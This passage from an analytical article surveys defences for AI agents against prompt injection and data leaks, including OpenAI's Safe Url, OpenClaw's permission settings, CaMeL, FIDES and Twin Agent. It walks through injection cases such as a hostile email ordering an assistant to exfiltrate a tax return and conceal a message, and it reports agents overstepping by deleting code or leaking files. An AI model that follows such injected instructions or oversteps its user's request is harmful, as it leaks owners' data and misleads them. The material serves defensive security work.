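2. ChatGPT looks for that exact address in an index of public pages. A crawler built the index by scanning the web, with no access to users' conversations or accounts.
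3. If the address is in the index, the page loads without a question.
4. If it isn't, ChatGPT treats the address as unverified. It either tells the agent to try another website or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. The user can then decide whether to open it.

OpenAI decided against a simple list of trusted sites because a trusted site may redirect visitors to a different site. It also worried that a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would stop reading them.

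The lookup relies on the idea that an address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. It doesn't search the address for private data, so a harmless page that the crawler hasn't found yet can trigger the same warning as an attempt to steal data. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*, ChatGPT asks for confirmation of every link on websites that ask OpenAI not to catalogue them.

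In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that most of the attacks it knows of fail before the Safe Url check, because the model refuses to cooperate. When an attack does convince the model, Safe Url either shows the user the information that would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI doesn't explain in either post how ChatGPT chooses between asking and blocking. The check covers page visits and bookmarks in the Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long research tasks. Small applications inside ChatGPT run in a sandbox that detects unexpected communication and asks for the user's consent.

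Neither post gives a success rate. *The Framing Gap* (2026) offers the closest thing to an outside measurement. It tested whether hostile content could make an agent reveal a secret. The model leaked the secret in up to 100% of trials through OpenAI's API, but in none of 48 valid trials in ChatGPT. The ChatGPT result is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6%. The researchers could not see inside the product, so they do not attribute the result to any particular mechanism, and Safe Url may have played no part in it.

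Rehberger reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in early 2023. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger writes that OpenAI added a first defence that December, but that it had gaps and was missing from the iPhone and Mac apps. Rehberger considers the current version a significant improvement but not a complete solution. Small leaks are still possible because an agent reveals a little information when it chooses between several public pages. OpenAI's developers also have to remember to use the check in every new feature.

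### When a permitted channel leaks

Anthropic has a similar rule for Claude's web tool. According to Willison, the tool was supposed to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but it could also follow links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed that a hostile site could use this exception to learn a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then removed the exception.

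In May 2026, researchers found that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could leak data through emails to its own user, which it could send without approval. The emails could include images stored on outside websites, and opening such an email sent those websites a request that could carry data. Salesforce had limited the sites from which its agent could load images, but the registration of one approved domain had expired. Security researchers bought the domain and received customer data from their own test.

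The home assistant has the same weakness if its owner uses a chat app that previews links. When the assistant's reply contains a link, the app may request the page before anyone clicks. PromptArmor lists OpenClaw on Telegram as exposed to this by default. An owner who has restricted outgoing mail to a few people could still lose data through a reply that only the owner sees.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available to ordinary accounts in June 2026, closes more of these channels by limiting ChatGPT's outgoing network requests. Willison likes it because the limits don't depend on a model's judgement. He also points out that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings don't fully protect users against a determined attacker. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, recommends the mode for people at higher risk and acknowledges that it makes ChatGPT less useful.

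### OpenClaw's layers

OpenClaw gives owners most of the tools they need to contain an agent but leaves much of the setup to them. In January 2026, OpenClaw observed that most failures were cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked," rather than clever exploits. Its advice therefore began with deciding who may message the agent.

The owner can set the assistant to accept private messages from everyone, from no one, only from people on a list, or from new senders once the owner approves them by code. In a group, the owner can make the assistant respond only when someone mentions it, and can limit how much of the conversation it reads. These settings stop a hostile chat message from a stranger, but not a hostile email that the assistant opens for its owner.

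One installation can run several agents with different powers. OpenClaw's examples are a personal agent with full access, a family agent that can only read files, and a public agent that can't access files or run commands. OpenClaw (2026) warned in February against ever combining an inbox that several people can write to with broad access to tools.

**Sandboxing.** As of September 2026, OpenClaw's sandbox was still off by default, so tools ran directly on the owner's computer. When the owner turns it on, tools run inside it but the gateway stays outside. OpenClaw calls the sandbox "not a perfect security boundary", but it limits which files and programs a misled model can reach.

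**Command approvals.** The owner can forbid commands, allow those on a list or require approval for each one. A list can permit much more than it appears to, because allowing Python lets the assistant run almost any program written in it. Anthropic says such broad permissions are common among Claude Code users. OpenClaw has a setting that requires approval when the model supplies the program's code as part of the command, even if Python is on the list.

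OpenClaw recommends giving untrusted text to a separate reader agent that has no tools, or can only read, and passing its summary to the main agent. The owner has to set up these restrictions. OpenClaw's Gmail connection puts each message in a separate conversation, but the agent that reads it keeps all its tools and file permissions. Agents can also message each other by default, so the owner has to limit which ones the reader can contact. The summary may still repeat a hostile instruction. Designs that split the model's work try to solve this problem.

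All these limits depend on the agent being unable to change them, which OpenClaw's earlier guard on its settings failed to ensure.

### From "model last" to "first and cheapest layer"

In January, OpenClaw described its approach as identity first, scope next and model last. Owners should decide who could talk to the assistant, then where it could act, and then assume that an attacker could manipulate the model. By September, OpenClaw was calling the choice of model the "first and cheapest layer".

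The two statements conflict less than they seem to. The January list ranked the layers by how far an owner should rely on them. The September advice is about what to do first, and choosing a better model only means changing one setting. OpenClaw already recommended Claude Opus 4.5 in January because it was good at recognising injections. In September, OpenClaw still told owners to use sandboxes, approvals and tool restrictions wherever they couldn't accept the damage from a successful attack.

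OpenClaw changed its view of the model because it had better evidence. It now cites the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, where some models resisted attacks far better than others, and concludes that a resistant model is a real protection, not just a "soft guardrail". But it adds that adaptive attackers still beat leading defences, and that smaller and older models are much easier to steer.

The Arena's results are a good reason to choose a more resistant model. They are a weaker reason to relax the other layers of defense, because the Arena's attack success rates mostly leave out harm that the agent didn't hide. Choosing a better model takes the least effort from the owner, but the best models usually cost more to run, and that expense adds up for an assistant that runs all day to read every incoming email.

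### One hostile email, four configurations

Suppose a stranger sends an email instructing the home assistant to send the owner's tax return to an outside address, and to mark a message from the roofer as read so that the owner won't notice that the roofer is now coming on Tuesday. Assume the email completely misleads the model.

| Configuration | What the limits stop | What the owner can still lose |
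|---|---|---|
| All powers on, with no sandbox or approvals | Nothing | The tax return, other files, stored logins, and anything that someone can do in the owner's name |
| The same powers, but the owner approves commands and outgoing messages | Whatever the owner refuses | Whatever the owner approves by habit, data in web addresses, and the roofer's message |
| Messages only to five named people, web pages only from a public index, link previews off, and commands in a sandbox with no network | Sending the tax return to the stranger, except for small leaks | Files in the sandbox, privacy or accuracy in messages to the five people, and the roofer's message |
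| A reader with no tools, which summarises new mail for the owner | All direct actions | An accurate summary |

When all of the assistant's powers are enabled, safety depends entirely on the model. Losing the tax return may not be the worst outcome, because the assistant could also plant a note that affects later sessions or forward the email to the owner's friends.

Approval requests help if the owner reads them. An owner who behaves like the testers in Anthropic's experiment would usually approve sending the tax return. If the assistant can open web pages without asking, it may be able to leak the return that way, without sending a message. Requiring approval for every page would close that route but add dozens of requests a day, which would make the owner less likely to read any of them.

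If the assistant can send messages only to people on an approved list, and that restriction works, the theft fails however persuasive the email is. The assistant might still tell the neighbour the wrong day or mention the owner's income to somebody on the list. It could also delete files in any folder that the sandbox lets it change, so the owner needs backups.

The reader can't send, delete or mark anything, but it could leave the roofer's message out of its summary or report that the visit is still on Thursday. Its summary could also contain a link, so link previews have to be off here too. If the summary goes to a main agent instead of the owner, any hostile sentence in it reaches an agent that can act, and the possible damage is limited only by that agent's permissions.

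The reader can't do the roofing job either. It could report that an invoice has arrived, but the owner would have to file it, update the calendar and write to the neighbour. For an owner who wants that work done, the version with restricted recipients is probably the best of the four. It does most of what the owner asked for, and the worst outcome is a confused neighbour or some lost files rather than a stolen tax return.

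### Harm inside the task

The roofer's message is at risk in all four configurations because no permission rule can protect it without stopping the assistant from doing part of its job. The owner wants the assistant to sort mail and mark unimportant messages as read. A rule can check which tool the assistant uses and on whose mail, but both are correct here. The assistant's mistake is judging the message unimportant. The Arena's scenario with the hidden contract deadline posed the same problem.

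Meta states that the Rule of Two isn't enough to prevent "lower consequence" results of injection, such as misinformation in the agent's reply. OpenAI similarly warns that hostile text in a file or a stored web page can still make an answer less accurate in Lockdown Mode. But a wrong answer that makes the owner miss a contract deadline may harm them more than a leaked home address would.

Platforms can limit how much harm a permitted action does. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service employee whose refunds are capped, which limits the harm even when the employee believes a lie. An inbox has no obvious equivalent of a cap, but the platform could make the assistant's actions reversible. It could also use ordinary code to show the owner every evening which messages the assistant had marked as read. An owner who looked at the list would find the roofer's message, perhaps in time. But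 the list would be tedious, and people might soon treat it the way they treat permission prompts.

### Limits that help without an injection

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it goes further than the user wanted, it makes an honest mistake, an injection misleads it, or the model has goals of its own. Blocking the action works in all four cases. Anthropic has recorded internal cases of the first two, including an agent that deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction and one that uploaded an engineer's login token to a company computing cluster.

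Auto mode is meant mainly for such cases, but it doesn't catch all of them. In Anthropic's early tests, it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic later examined sessions that its safety system had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference may partly reflect which users and tasks ended up in each mode, but it fits the results of the experiment with paid testers.

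OpenClaw had an accident of this kind on its first day, without any prompt injection. A friendly tester asked the assistant to list the files in its home directory and share the result, and it posted the whole list in a group chat. Either a sandbox without access to that directory or a rule against running commands for people in a group would have prevented the leak.

Checks on outgoing data can also catch leaks that no attacker caused. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks where to buy a car, and ChatGPT uses their home city to give a link with "London" in the URL. The link may be useful, but opening it reveals the user's city to the website. A confirmation prompt lets the user decide whether that matters.

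Keeping untrusted text away from the agent helps less in these cases, since the agent can misunderstand its owner without reading anything from a stranger. The reader agent is useful mainly because its few powers limit the damage from both its own mistakes and successful attacks.

These measures do little about a stolen email token, although a read-only token would limit the damage, if the service offers one. A sandbox can contain a malicious skill's code, but OpenClaw runs plugins, a more deeply integrated kind of add-on, inside the gateway, so the tool sandbox doesn't contain them. OpenClaw advises owners to treat plugins as trusted code and to install only those from sources they trust.

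## Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A reader agent without tools can't do harm directly, but its summary may carry a stranger's instruction to an agent that has tools. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action that could damage the system or its surroundings. The agent's output must also be safe, so it can't contain a link that leaks data or a sentence that steers another agent.

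Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on the current kind of language model can reliably meet this rule, so they ask which narrower agents developers can already build safely. Their answer resembles the prepared statements that protect databases from SQL injection. The system decides what it will do before the untrusted text arrives, and ordinary software enforces that decision. This limits what an attacker can achieve by fooling the model, though the model is no harder to fool.

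### Six patterns and what they give up

The paper describes six patterns for building such agents. (LLM stands for large language model.)

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a few fixed actions and never sees the results | The model can't use anything it finds |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading outside content | The plan can't change, and hostile text can still alter the wording of an email the agent sends |
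| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a limited answer, such as yes or no, and a later step combines the answers | Any detail that doesn't fit the limited answer |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model uses the tools, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text and returns results that the privileged model can pass on but not see | The privileged model can't react to what the text contains |
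| Code then execute | The privileged model writes a complete program, which then runs on the untrusted data | The program has to anticipate everything, and hostile text can still alter the content it handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | The reply can't draw on details of the message |

Suppose the home assistant is asked to find this month's invoices and send them to an accountant. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file counted as an invoice, but they could also get a file counted by sending a real invoice. The hostile file can't make the assistant open other files.

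Context minimisation protects against hostile text in the user's message, while the other five patterns mainly deal with content from elsewhere. An action selector would be safe but nearly useless for the roofing request, because it couldn't compare two prices. For an assistant that handles email and a calendar, the paper considers plan-then-execute, dual LLM and code-then-execute.

### CaMeL, step by step

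CaMeL, which researchers from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in March 2025, follows the code-then-execute pattern. It has a privileged model, a quarantined model and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program. Suppose the owner asks the home assistant to find the roofer's latest email and tell the neighbour which day the work starts.

1. The privileged model reads the owner's request and the descriptions of the tools. It has not seen any email. It writes a short program, roughly like this:

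```
email = find_latest_email(from = "the roofer")
day = ask_quarantined_model("Which day does the work start?", email)
send_message(to = "the neighbour", text = "The roofers start on " + day)
```

2. The interpreter runs the first line. It stores the roofer's message under the name `email` and records where it came from. The privileged model never sees the text.

3. The second line gives the message to the quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return an answer. It returns "Thursday". The interpreter stores this as `day` and records that it came from the email.

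4. Before running the third line, the interpreter checks the policy for sending messages. The owner chose the recipient, and only the day comes from outside, so a sensible policy would let the message go.

Now suppose the email also contains an instruction to send the owner's tax return to an outside address. Even if the quarantined model follows the instruction, it can only return a bad value for `day`. No line of the program opens the tax return, and nothing in the email can add one. At worst, the neighbour gets a wrong date or a strange sentence. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this property control flow integrity, meaning that the planner alone determines which tool calls can run, in what order and under what conditions.

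Control flow integrity isn't always enough. If the owner asks the assistant to send the house plans to the foreman named in the email, the program has to take the address from the email. If that address is false, the assistant would send the plans to a stranger even though the program hasn't changed. The interpreter records where the address came from, so a policy can block recipients whose addresses came from an untrusted source, or require the owner's approval first.

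*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026), a comparison of agent defences, rates CaMeL as fully enforcing protection of both the program and the data. This rating applies to the design, and an implementation can fall short of it. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that attacks using planted false data still succeeded in 23% of tests with CaMeL's policies switched on, partly because the published code lost track of which values were untrusted.

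### The cost of planning in advance

CaMeL stops the standard attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks, but it also keeps the agent from completing many of the tasks. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, tested CaMeL with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without a defence, the agent completed 61.9% of its tasks, and 41.5% of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 30.9%. They gave the planner three attempts instead of the usual ten to reduce computing costs, and they report that the original CaMeL paper reached about 35% with ten.

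*AgentSys* (2026) found a similar loss with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. CaMeL again stopped every attack but cut the number of completed tasks by more than half. Both comparisons come from papers that propose a competing design, and both used small models that are now old. CaMeL would probably lose fewer tasks with a stronger planner, since Foerster and colleagues found that the planner's quality mattered more than the quarantined model's.

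Some of the loss comes from incomplete documentation of tools' outputs. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and work out its format, but CaMeL's planner has to write code that handles the output before seeing any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, had to add a full description of each tool's output to get reasonable results. Developers need to write these descriptions only once for each set of tools.

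A better description can't help when what needs doing depends on the untrusted text. If the owner says "do whatever the roofer needs before Thursday", nobody can write the program without reading the roofer's email, in which the roofer might ask for a photograph of the roof, a signed form or a parking space. Researchers call such tasks data-dependent. They are hard for any design that separates planning from reading, because the owner wants the actions to depend on a stranger's text.

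When an agent operates a computer through its screen, the planner has to foresee every window and pop-up. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write programs with many branches, while a quarantined model looked at the screen and reported what was there. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

On 109 tasks that an unprotected agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved, this version of CaMeL solved 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts. The paper's abstract reports the 57% figure. The unprotected agent would probably also have failed some of these tasks on a second run, but an owner who asks once should still expect a success rate closer to 28%.

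An attacker can also exploit the program's many branches. A deceptive web page can make the quarantined model return false information, which sends the program down a branch that suits the attacker. The attacker can't add a branch, but an existing one might already lead to the wrong website. Foerster and colleagues tried two ways of cross-checking the quarantined model's output, and some attacks got past both.

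### Labels that travel with the data

CaMeL's interpreter records where each value came from. Microsoft's FIDES does something similar by giving each piece of data two labels, with exact rules for combining them. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the system.

The integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted". Anything based on both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data, and anything based on two sources is open only to people who could read both. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't supposed to see the figures yet, has also written. Once the agent has read both emails, the label on anything it writes is

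{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't send its reply to Marco without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco, the result would be {Alex, Marco}, and the reply could go out. The rule prevents a leak here even though nobody is attacking.

FIDES checks the labels before each tool call, using two basic policies. An action with consequences may run only if trusted data led to it. Data may be sent only to people allowed to read it. For tools that send data, a developer can require both conditions or accept either one. If either is enough, the owner can send the tax return to a new accountant, because the owner's request is trusted, but an injected email can't cause the same disclosure.

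A model's output has to carry the combined labels of everything in its prompt. In an ordinary program, engineers can trace a value through each step to confirm, for example, that the total on an invoice doesn't depend on the customer's name. A language model mixes all its input to produce each word, so an injected sentence can change which tool the model requests even if none of the sentence's words appear in the request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists separating these influences as an open research problem. Costa and colleagues mention experimental methods for identifying which messages affected an answer, but FIDES takes the cautious approach of combining all the labels.

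Under that rule, nearly everything soon counts as untrusted, or "tainted". Once the home assistant reads one email from a stranger, its whole conversation is tainted, along with every tool call it requests. It then needs approval to file the invoice or write to the neighbour, even though the owner asked for both.

When a tool returns data that would taint the conversation, FIDES delays the taint by storing the data in a variable and giving the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, have a quarantined model process it, or read its contents, which taints the conversation. FIDES chooses one action at a time, so it can adapt when a task requires it, whereas CaMeL writes the whole plan in advance.

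The planner can also ask the quarantined model a question with a limited set of answers. A yes-or-no answer to "does this email request a meeting?" leaves an attacker almost no room to insert an instruction, so a policy might let the planner act on it. In the roofing example, the answer could be restricted to one of seven days. A hostile email could still cause the model to return the wrong day, but it could not pass arbitrary text to the planner.

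### What FIDES achieved

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo using OpenAI's GPT-4o, with and without the policy checks. The injection counts leave out cases they judged harmless or wrongly scored. The other columns show the share of tasks each agent completed without an attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
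| Ordinary agent with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The 8-point advantage that the paper reports for FIDES is over an ordinary agent under the same checks. Averaged over the four kinds of work, FIDES completed 50% of tasks with the checks, while the ordinary agent completed 42% with them and 84% without them. Hiding data in variables therefore recovered about a fifth of the tasks lost to the checks. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's advantage over the ordinary agent grew to 16 points.

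Many of the failures were by design. More than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks are data-dependent, and some banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. A system that blocks instructions from untrusted sources has to block the file's instructions too, unless someone marks the file as trusted.

The zeros in the table depend on two choices. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with the checks on. Costa and colleagues discounted cases like these because the checks had blocked the action, the policy allowed it, or the injection had only changed some text. They also labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. This fairly tests whether the checks work when the labels are right, but a developer has to label the data without knowing where attackers will write.

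### Fewer questions for the owner

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such results make FIDES and CaMeL look worse than they are. Researchers usually count a task as failed if the protected agent would have needed a person's approval. They then compare that agent with an unprotected one that never asks for approval, although real products often ask before consequential actions. The paper instead counts how many tasks an agent can finish without asking, if it must ask before any action it can't show is safe.

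Labels help the agent finish more tasks without asking for approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks without asking. FIDES finished 50.1%, and the team's improved version, Prudentia, finished 59.1%. Prudentia's planner takes the policies into account and tries to avoid opening untrusted data unnecessarily.

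Prudentia can also ask the owner to vouch for a piece of data. If an email lists ten jobs, the owner can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if the owner vouches for a hostile email, everything in it becomes trusted, and the checks no longer restrict what the email can cause.

The comparison assumes people refuse dangerous requests, but few testers did so in Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts. Testers refused more often early in a session, so an agent that asks for approval less often might get more careful answers. Kolluri and colleagues did not test this and leave the design of the prompts to future work.

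### Twin Agent and its short hints

Hu and colleagues designed Twin Agent, published in July 2026, for work that nobody can plan in advance, such as fixing a software bug. It uses two nearly identical agents. The Explore Agent reads everything, including untrusted text, but can't perform privileged actions. Only the Safe Agent can perform those, and it never sees the untrusted text. Before each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a hint of at most 100 or 200 characters, depending on the task. Another model screens each hint for injections.

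The hints can be short because the Safe Agent already has most of the information it needs. If it is searching the wrong file, a few words can redirect it. Hu and colleagues also observe that attacks on the strongest recent models tend to need long persuasive passages, which don't fit in a hint.

On AgentDojo, Twin Agent completed 62.9% of tasks, slightly more than the unprotected agent, and 0.1% of attacks succeeded. But the completion rate for Slack tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, while it rose for the other three kinds of task. Hu and colleagues also tested Twin Agent on 232 bug reports with injected instructions. Without a defence, GPT-5.2 followed the injected instructions 97% of the time. With Twin Agent, it never followed them and fixed about as many bugs as before. Running two agents cost roughly twice as much as running one.

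Those attacks didn't target Twin Agent's design. When Hu and colleagues wrote attacks that did, they easily got the Explore Agent to pass on hostile hints. The screening model missed at least one such hint in 57 of the 232 cases, and in 11 of those (4.7% of all cases) the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action. Hu and colleagues reran the 11 attacks five times each, and none succeeded, so they concluded that the defense's failures were random. But zero successes in 55 runs is compatible with a true success rate of about 5%, and random failures still help an attacker who can submit many bug reports.

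Twin Agent "provides no formal guarantees", according to its paper. Longer hints made the agent more useful but also easier to attack, so the developer has to choose a length by testing. Unlike CaMeL's protection over which actions run, Twin Agent's protection depends on how persuasive a text can be, and a better attacker might fit more persuasion into 100 characters. Twin Agent may still be a good choice for a programmer whose alternative is an unprotected agent, since CaMeL's fixed plans suit this kind of work badly.

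### In products

In May 2026, Microsoft added an experimental version of FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts public bug reports. An attacker submits a report with instructions to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a comment. Even if the agent is fooled and reads the file, the framework blocks the comment or asks a person to review it, because the file is labeled "private" and the comment tool accepts only public data.

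Like FIDES, this version hides untrusted results from the main model by default. However, the framework treats any data source that a developer forgets to label as trusted and public. An unlabeled email tool could let in the text that the system is meant to control. Microsoft says it is considering the opposite default, which would be safer but would probably produce more unnecessary blocks.

Microsoft and GitHub have also added experimental labels to GitHub's connector for agents and to Copilot CLI, a coding assistant. The labels mark files and bug reports from public projects as untrusted and those from private projects as trusted. This would stop the attack in which a public bug report causes an agent to publish private code. The rule is rough, because an employee may have copied a customer's email into a private project, where it would be labeled trusted. In Copilot CLI, the labels don't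 yet cover every tool or other companies' connectors.

Google Chrome's User Alignment Critic was partly inspired by CaMeL and the dual LLM pattern. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes it as a second model that compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto the action. It receives a description of the action but no raw web content, so a web page can't inject instructions into it directly. The main planner still reads web pages, and Parker calls the planner inherently vulnerable to injection. Chrome therefore relies on the critic to catch actions caused by hostile text, whereas CaMeL keeps that text from reaching the model that chooses the actions.

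Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use for a task. Google designed one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type, but at first implemented only the second. Google (2026) has since recommended critics to developers of other agents, noting that critics typically aren't shown untrusted content.

### What the guarantees cover

If the labels, policies and software are correct, CaMeL and FIDES guarantee that untrusted text can't cause an action that the policy forbids. This includes attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas an attack success rate only measures the attacks tested. But the guarantee covers only actions, and false information can also harm an owner. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the quarantined model to write an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person as planned. A policy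 could forbid sending any text based on untrusted data, but then the agent couldn't forward summaries of strangers' emails.

The policy checks also do not correct a model's bad judgement. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid a transaction's description from GPT-4o because the description was untrusted. GPT-4o classified the transaction as suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without reading the description. This broke no policy because the decision relied on the amount, which was trusted data.

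The guarantee also depends on the policy. If the owner's policy lets anyone named in an email receive files, the interpreter will send files to an attacker named in one, even though it correctly records where the address came from. FIDES also deliberately allows some small leaks. Someone who can watch which tools an agent uses, and in what order, may learn something about the private data behind its choices. Costa and colleagues decided that preventing this would block too many useful actions.

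Both systems assume that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy. A skill from a dishonest author breaks that assumption. The planner reads the skill's description before it writes a plan, so hostile instructions there can shape the plan. The skill's code can also do harm without going through the planner. Hostile text that the user pastes into a request can shape the plan too. The assistant's saved notes would have to keep their labels between sessions.

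A stolen key bypasses all of this, because a thief who logs in to the owner's email directly makes no tool call for the interpreter to check.
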